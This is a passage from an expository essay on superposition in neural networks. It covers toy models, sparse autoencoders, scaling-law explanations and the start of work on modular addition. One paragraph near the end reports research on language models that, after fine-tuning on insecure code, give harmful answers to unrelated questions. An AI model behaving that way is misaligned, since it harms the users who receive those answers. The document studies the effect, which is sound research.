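Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

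The idea is geometrically plausible. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. However, nobody had a list of InceptionV1's features to check the idea against, so Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### The model

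Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues think of them as the neurons of an imaginary larger network in which every neuron has one meaning. A feature is active with probability p and otherwise equals zero. When it is active, its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

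h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, which gives the feature's direction in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

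The output for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

with the sum running over all the other features j. The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the others. It vanishes if their directions are at right angles to Wᵢ.

For the linear control, Elhage and colleagues adapted the analysis of deep linear networks by Saxe and colleagues and found that the loss behaves like

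Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing a feature makes the first sum smaller, which they call the feature benefit. Storing more than m features makes the second sum larger, and in a linear network this always cancels the benefit. The control therefore stores the m most important features and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes the second sum. If features are rare enough, most inputs that are not entirely zero have just one active feature. When that feature has the value 1, the loss is

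Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Interference that pushes an inactive feature's output below zero now causes no error, because the ReLU sets that output to zero, the correct value. A negative bias b can cancel small positive interference by bringing the output down to zero or below before the ReLU is applied. The remaining error comes mainly from inputs in which several features are active at once.

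### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden number.

The network can store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is inactive, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.3.

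In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the squared errors add up to 2 min(x₁, x₂)². The probability that both values exceed t is (1 − t)², which means that the smaller one has the density 2(1 − t). Its average square is

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The average error when both features are active is therefore 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Both are active with probability p², so sharing the dimension gives an expected error of p²/3.

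Alternatively, the network can store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always output the mean of the second, p/2. Its error is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4, because the average of x₂² is p/3 and the square of the mean is p²/4.

Sharing is better if

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping one feature |
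|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension would produce twice the loss of dropping a feature at every p, even with the best bias. An x₁ of 0.8 would lower the output for x₂ to −0.8 before the bias, and no constant bias could correct this for every input.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that the result does not depend on the values being spread evenly between 0 and 1. For small p, the gain from storing an extra feature is proportional to p, while the loss from interference between two independent features is proportional to p². If the features are rare enough, the network therefore always does better by storing at least one more feature than it has dimensions.

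### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The resulting map has three regions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions along its single dimension.

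A calculation like the one above produces a similar map. If the second feature has importance I, and I is at most 1, sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is then better if

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If the two features are equally important, the threshold for p is again 4/7, but if the second is only a tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16. A less important feature must therefore be rarer to be worth storing.

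At the boundary, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because the loss of the second arrangement falls below that of the first. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, though they say they use the term in a looser sense. Unlike the phase transition in the Ising model, the jump does not require an infinite system.

The calculation compares fixed weights, but training can adjust them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually, which explains why the map is blurry where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth arrangement, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two features for both. When the features are equally important, this arrangement has exactly the same loss as dropping one feature and using the best bias,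 so it does not affect the comparison at 4/7.

### Pentagons and other shapes

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, what the network stores again depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles. If each is active 20% of the time, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 10%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. A fully active feature then adds about 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative bias reduces the positive interference.

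Networks with 20 features and five dimensions, and with 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, starting with pairs of less important features stored in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To describe the result, they defined a feature's dimensionality as

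Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension of its own has a dimensionality of 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The features clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
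| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Interference acts somewhat like this repulsion. The network can also combine shapes. For example, five features in three dimensions may form a triangle and, at right angles to it, a pair pointing in opposite directions, with no interference between the two groups.

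The regularity depends on the features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature.

In much larger versions of the model, the precise shapes may matter less. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, although all of them were alike. As the hidden layer became wider, the fraction that the network stored rose continuously until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues predicted this well with an approximation that treats interference as random noise and ignores the exact shapes. The width needed to store every feature grows roughly as

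E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features.

### Computing with shared neurons

This model does not yet explain polysemantic neurons. Rotating all the directions in its hidden layer leaves WᵀW unchanged, and therefore also the outputs, so the individual hidden numbers have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave another network a ReLU in the hidden layer too, and a task that requires it. The network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which could now be anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because

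|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this method. With 100 features and 40 neurons, it would have room for only 20 features if it kept them separate. When the features were always active, each neuron handled a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at p = 0.001 all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as in InceptionV1.

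Elhage and colleagues worked out how some of the shared neurons function. One type of neuron receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2, and sends its value to A's output with a weight of 1/2 and to B's with a weight of 2. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be 0. If B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron correctly adds 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. The interference is therefore mostly from A to B. A second neuron pushes B's output down strongly when A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

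This shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, at least for one simple function, the absolute value. Elhage and colleagues left open whether that function is typical. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies the question mathematically, but it too relies on idealizing assumptions to keep the problem manageable.

Superposition also made the networks easier to fool. Because features overlap, an attacker can change the output for an important feature by slightly changing many others. In the networks that reconstruct their input, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition developed.

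### Which results should carry over to real networks

Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately false, while others are simplified versions of what Elhage and colleagues believe about real networks.

| Assumption | What Elhage and colleagues expected of real networks |
|---|---|
| Most features are inactive for any given input | True of many features; most tokens, for example, do not refer to Martin Luther King |
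| There are more features than dimensions | Probably true, since language models seem to know of more people than they have neurons |
| Some features matter more than others | True |
| Each feature has its own direction | Mostly true, though still a hypothesis |
| Active features have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | An arbitrary choice |
| Features occur independently | False of many features |
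| All features are equally rare and, in the experiments on shapes, equally important | Almost certainly false |
| Researchers know what the features are | False |
| The task is to reconstruct the input | A stand-in for storing features that later layers will use |

In "Toy Models of Superposition", the researchers expected superposition to occur in real networks, along with the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the vulnerability to attacks. They were much less sure about the geometry, which seemed almost "too elegant to be true", and about the sudden jumps between shapes during training. Others at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results. This makes a programming error unlikely, but it isn't evidence about larger networks.

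Later work mostly supports this division. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, changed both the task and the nonlinear function. Their network had to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs, using neurons that square their input. Each feature again received a whole dimension, part of one or none, depending on its rarity and importance. But the features formed one large, less orderly group instead of pentagons and tetrahedrons, so the three outcomes are more robust than the shapes.

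Dropping the assumption of independence changes the geometry further. Elhage and colleagues found that their network stores features that occur together at right angles if it can, and side by side if it cannot. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. Because "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, interference between them helps the network reconstruct both. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they accompany. With only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference "structural" when it occurs between related features and "incidental" when it arises only from a lack of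 space. The original model has only incidental interference because its features are independent.

One of the toy model's false assumptions, that every feature is known, makes it useful for checking methods for interpreting networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it this way. A method that fails to find the right components in the toy model is unlikely to be reliable on a network whose features nobody knows.

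### What the model explains

The model gives a how-actually explanation of the small networks themselves, because researchers chose the features, can read all the weights, and can calculate why overlapping directions reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" here, rather than just a convenient interpretation. The model also disproves the assumption that a network representing features as directions can store no more features than it has dimensions.

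The toy model gives only a how-possibly explanation of the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. The neuron could respond to both cats and cars because the network stores more features than it has neurons. But, as Scherlis and colleagues point out, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a network with two neurons stores two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features.

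Elhage and colleagues support their model by noting that it agrees with earlier observations of real networks. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. In the model, superposition increases as features become rarer, and they suggest that later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears instead of edges. This would explain the pattern, but they had not measured how rare the features were, and they list estimating this among their open questions.

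Like a deep linear network, the model is embedded in the mathematics of training, but that mathematics does not determine which features occur in photographs or text, how rare they are, or how often they occur together. Researchers must learn this from real data and real networks before they can say that superposition explains a particular polysemantic neuron.

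## Whether superposition explains large language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they can't directly check whether the model stores them in superposition. Many have therefore started by assuming superposition and building a tool to undo it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose that a layer's activation vector h is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set. It may then be possible to work out the directions from many examples of h. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that researchers train for this purpose. Its first layer expands h into a much longer list of numbers, and its second layer uses them to rebuild h:

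fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The autoencoder learns the vectors eᵢ, dᵢ and c and the numbers bᵢ, and dᵢ is the direction that entry i stands for. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes activity so that most of the fᵢ are zero for any given h. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many researchers call the fᵢ latents, to distinguish them from the features that the language model uses.

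In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and found many latents with recognisable meanings. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reported similar success, but they call superposition only "one hypothesised cause" of neurons with several meanings.

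Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers changed the activity of selected latents, the model's output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations of those latents.

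These interventions are good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in Claude 3 Sonnet and that these directions affect what the model writes. Superposition is a further claim about how many such directions there are.

### Why counting latents does not count features

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, and a dictionary of 34 million latents may seem to confirm this. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats such results as direct evidence of superposition, because millions of features in a much smaller space must overlap.

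But researchers choose the number of latents before training starts. An autoencoder with 34 million latents has 34 million directions in a much smaller space, so these directions would overlap no matter what the language model did. Many of them may also be useless. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

An autoencoder can also split one feature into many latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features in a 100-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best one with two. Anyone who chose the autoencoder with the lower loss and counted each latent as a feature would therefore have wrongly inferred superposition, since 100 dimensions are more than enough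 to represent two features without it.

Latents can also be compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a first had found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents, but it accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions using about four latents for each.

Templeton and colleagues did not set out to test superposition. They write that their method is the natural one "if one believes these hypotheses", meaning superposition and the idea that features are directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that autoencoders and similar methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

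### A scaling law from overlapping directions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) investigated why a language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as the model gets larger. They derived a number from a toy model and compared it with measurements of language models.

Liu and colleagues kept the network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n features into m numbers and reconstructs them with a ReLU, but made some features more frequent than others. In one version, the probability that feature i is active is proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With enough weight decay, the network stored roughly its m most frequent features, each in its own dimension, and left out the rest. A reversed setting, which pulls every feature's vector towards length 1,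 made the network store all the features. They call the two outcomes weak and strong superposition. Their largest experiments used 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features and is proportional to the sum of their frequencies. If the frequencies fall as 1/i^α with α above 1, the sum over all features after the m-th is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). With an α of 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

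Under strong superposition, the network ignores nothing, and the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between the features' directions.

The size of these overlaps follows from geometry. The squared components of a direction of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. If the other features' directions are spread evenly through the space, their squared overlaps with this direction also average 1/m. Training cannot do much better. Among ν directions of length 1, the largest squared overlap is at least

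(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 0.03.

For many distributions of frequencies, the loss should then be proportional to 1/m, so that doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a straight-line decline. The prediction fails if a few features are far more common than the rest. At most about m²/2 directions can all have overlaps this small, so the network crowds the rarest features together. If α is above 1.5, the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1).

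### The measurements on language models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They examined the language-model head, the last matrix in the network, which has one row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the network's final vector. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, while the vector has at most a few thousand numbers.

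They tested four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. No token had a row of length zero, which they took as a sign of strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

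They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on the model's size, such as the part due to the unpredictability of language. They used the same C and a for all the models, but a separate L₀ for each combination of family and text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Both values are close to 1, but each is at least twice its stated uncertainty below it.

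Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They found the rule for the exponent by experiment and did not solve their toy model mathematically. They don't know why language models end up in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that the toy model needed. They did not study how loss depends on the amount of data or the length of training.

The toy model also has no transformer layers. Developers usually make wider models deeper too, and the added depth separately reduces the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to width and depth stay roughly in balance, so the total still falls approximately as 1/m. They expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion weights.

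### Whether a matching exponent is enough

The measurements of overlap support the explanation less than they may seem to. Any matrix with more rows than columns must have overlapping rows, and random rows would also have average squared overlaps of about 1/m. Measuring how evenly the overlaps in a language model are spread would be more informative, because in most of the toy models, the overlaps of the frequent features varied much less than those between random directions.

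The match in the loss exponent is more impressive, because Liu and colleagues did not adjust the toy model to get it. But other mechanisms also predict an exponent near 1. If the parts of a wide network do the same job with independent errors, averaging m of them makes the squared error proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, whereas language models have too little. Weak superposition would also give an exponent of 1 if the relevant features had an α of 2. Tokens have an α near 1, but the features that limit a language model may be more abstract than tokens, and nobody has measured their frequencies.

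Physicists accept the Ising model's critical exponents for fluids because the renormalization group explains why the shape of the molecules makes no difference to them. For language models, there is no similar argument that the transformer layers make no difference to the loss exponent, only the suggestion that their contribution to the loss scales at a similar rate. The minimalist justification for leaving them out is therefore incomplete.

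Shi and colleagues add that Liu and colleagues measured only the language-model head, not the layers before it. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. For example, researchers could train language models of the same width and depth but with different amounts of overlap, then compare their losses.

Controls of this kind have overturned an earlier conclusion about superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the training target slightly mixed the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Later networks shared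 their neurons among all the features, but only when trained with a loss that penalized large errors more heavily.

Until someone performs such a test on language models, superposition is a how-possibly explanation of their scaling law. It is better than most such explanations because it predicts a specific exponent that is close to the measured one.

### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on real text instead of independent features. They found circles and clusters, which depend on interference that improves the reconstruction.

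Interference can help a network reconstruct features. Suppose two features always have the same value x, and the network has one hidden number. If it stores them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), they cancel and both outputs are zero. If it stores them in the same direction, with W = (1/√2, 1/√2), the hidden number is √2x and both outputs are x. This reconstruction is perfect even without the ReLU, and each feature's output depends partly on interference from the other. The arrangement works badly only when one feature occurs without the other, because both outputs are then half the active feature's value.

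The shared direction also needs smaller weights. Their squares add up to 1, compared with 2 for the opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues show that this sum is about m for a network that relies on correlations in this way, and about n for one that stores every feature at full length. Weight decay therefore favours shared directions. In a network with 800 dimensions, the clusters of related words had become weak, but they reappeared when the researchers trained it with weight decay.

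When features are only imperfectly correlated, as most real ones are, a network can combine both methods. In the word experiment, the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared in a passage without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from wrongly outputting it.

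The best geometry also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues gave a network 12 features with circular correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

This is de-idealization guided by data rather than by a framework theory. The researchers replaced one false assumption and kept the rest of the model. The directions still overlapped, but they generally no longer formed pentagons or other regular shapes. The new arrangements look more like those in language models, where other researchers have found months and days arranged in circles and related features clustered together.

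The resemblance is not enough to identify the cause. Prieto and colleagues note that circles and maps can also arise without superposition, when a network represents a quantity it needs for a calculation. They trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not learn the arrangement from correlations. It still learned each city's coordinates, and a linear readout fitted to some of the cities placed the others correctly on a map. To tell the two cases apart in a language model, researchers would have to check whether a circle follows the pattern in which the words occur together.

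### Features that are not single directions

These circles also raise the question of what counts as a feature. Suppose a language model represents the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. If each day is a feature, the model stores seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition. If the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, there is no superposition.

Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the circular part of the activations while the model answered simple questions about days or months. This had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. So the answers depend on information in the circular part, but a circle that arose by compressing separate features could carry that information too.

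Other features may be curved. In one study, a language model represented its count along a curve, and an autoencoder covered the curve with many latents that each responded to a short stretch. Counting each latent as a feature would again exaggerate the number of features. Barez and colleagues conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation in some settings, but not a universal law. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers a more radical alternative, in which features are patterns of positive and negative signs across a model's dimensions and do not compete for perpendicular directions.

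### Shared neurons without a shortage of space

Neurons can also have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. Scherlis and colleagues raised the possibility that features do not line up with the neurons' axes. Lecomte and colleagues describe another explanation, incidental polysemanticity, which can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

At the start of training, the random weights connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. By chance, two features may have their strongest connection to the same neuron. Some training methods then strengthen each feature's strongest connection, so both features continue to share that neuron. Such overlaps are more common than one might expect, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. For example, if 100 features were each assigned at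 random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, although more than 900 neurons would remain unused.

Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained networks. Both explanations therefore describe something that can happen, and each may be correct for different neurons in the same language model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes.

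Some of the meanings attributed to neurons may come from the people interpreting them. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated single dimensions of BERT, an early language model from Google. The annotators found patterns in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A plausible description of what activates a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent what is described.

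Neurons that work together provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound words in language models. Individual neurons responded to a particular compound and also to unrelated phrases, but for one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. This is what one would expect if features shared neurons as Elhage and colleagues described. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result as superposition, but they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

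### Failures of the tool and failures of the hypothesis

One of the many faults researchers have found in sparse autoencoders is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on some instances of that concept. In Google's language model Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short". A more specific latent for "short" encoded the information about the first letter instead.

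The loss function rewards this behaviour. Suppose one feature means "begins with S" and another means "is the word 'short'", and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If the autoencoder uses one latent for each feature, the word "short" activates both, and the sum in the penalty is 2. If it instead adds the S direction to the latent for "short", that latent alone can reconstruct the activation just as accurately. Its direction has length √2, so the sum is only about 1.41.

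In this example, each of the two features has its own dimension, so absorption does not require superposition. Absorption is a problem with the method used to find features, and finding it in an autoencoder is no evidence against superposition in the language model. Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction for other faults, such as splitting one feature into many latents.

Doubts about autoencoders still matter for the superposition hypothesis, because the method's success was part of the case for it. In one test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder accounted for 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. When the data were generated differently and directions were matched in another way, it recovered almost all of them. They also found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored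 nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. Good scores are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the language model's own features.

The part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct may be more relevant to superposition itself. Some of it could be rare features that the autoencoders have not learned, but Engels and colleagues have proposed that it also contains a dense component, which is present for most inputs. The toy model favours superposition only when features are rare, so its argument would not apply to that component, though it could still apply to the rest.

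### Where the hypothesis stands

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition actually describes trained networks or is only a useful way of thinking about them.

Superposition in large language models is theoretically possible. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its width, even if later layers can read them only linearly, provided that few are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, the required width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

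Shi and colleagues describe how to test for superposition by counting features directly, but they found no such count for any trained network in their survey. Researchers would choose a layer with m dimensions, list a set of features in advance, and specify what kind of decoder is allowed and how accurately it must recover each feature. If one decoder could recover more than m of the features, the layer would hold them in superposition by this standard.

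After a successful count, researchers would still have to change the features and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected, because even a network with random weights makes many combinations of its inputs readable. They would also have to show that lack of space caused features to share a particular neuron before they could say that superposition explains why it has several meanings.

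Minegishi and colleagues argue that if training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. This might explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they trained a version of Gemma 2 without the half of the examples whose features were closest to those for toxic content, the number of harmful answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced harmful answers less. But having a language model judge which examples to remove worked about as well as using the features, so the result does not single out overlap as the cause.

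The strength of the evidence therefore varies widely across the parts of the toy account. Researchers have how-actually evidence that some concepts correspond to directions that affect a model's output. In the language-model head, the directions for tokens certainly overlap, because there are more tokens than dimensions. In the intermediate layers, superposition is a plausible how-possibly explanation of neurons with several meanings, and its role in the scaling law has the same status. The regular shapes have the least support, because they depend on features that are independent and similar to each other, and the features of real text are neither.

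## Networks that learn modular addition

In the toy models of superposition, researchers chose the features and watched how a network stored them. Small transformers trained on modular addition learn a method that nobody designed, so researchers had to work it out from the trained weights. Language models also add numbers, so researchers can check whether an explanation of the small network holds for a large one.

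To add two numbers modulo p, one adds them as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15, and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on simple mathematical tasks. The networks soon answered all their training examples correctly but failed on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

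Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

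A network can answer the training pairs by memorizing them, but it needs some general method to answer the other 70%.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by giving each one an angle of rotation, as a clock face does, and adding the angles.

The embedding, a matrix that supplies a vector for each input number, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. The cosine and sine together place each number on a circle. If k is 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle once, in order. If k is 14, each number is 14/113 of a full turn past the one before it.

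The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs in accordance with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output matrices give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c equal to a + b modulo 113 gets the highest score.

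The twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 has an angle of 210° and 8 an angle of 240°. The identities give

cos(sum) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin(sum) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, 2 and 4 each score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

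A single frequency would hardly separate the right answer from the wrong ones modulo 113. The right answer would score 1, and two wrong answers would score 0.998, whichever frequency the network used. The network instead adds the scores for five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

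### The interventions

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, they found only six frequencies of any strength out of a possible 56, and the rest of the network made significant use of just five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

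These patterns could still have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers changed parts of the trained network and measured its loss, which was 0.00000024 before the changes.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of the 433 neurons with the waves fitted to them | Rises by 3% |
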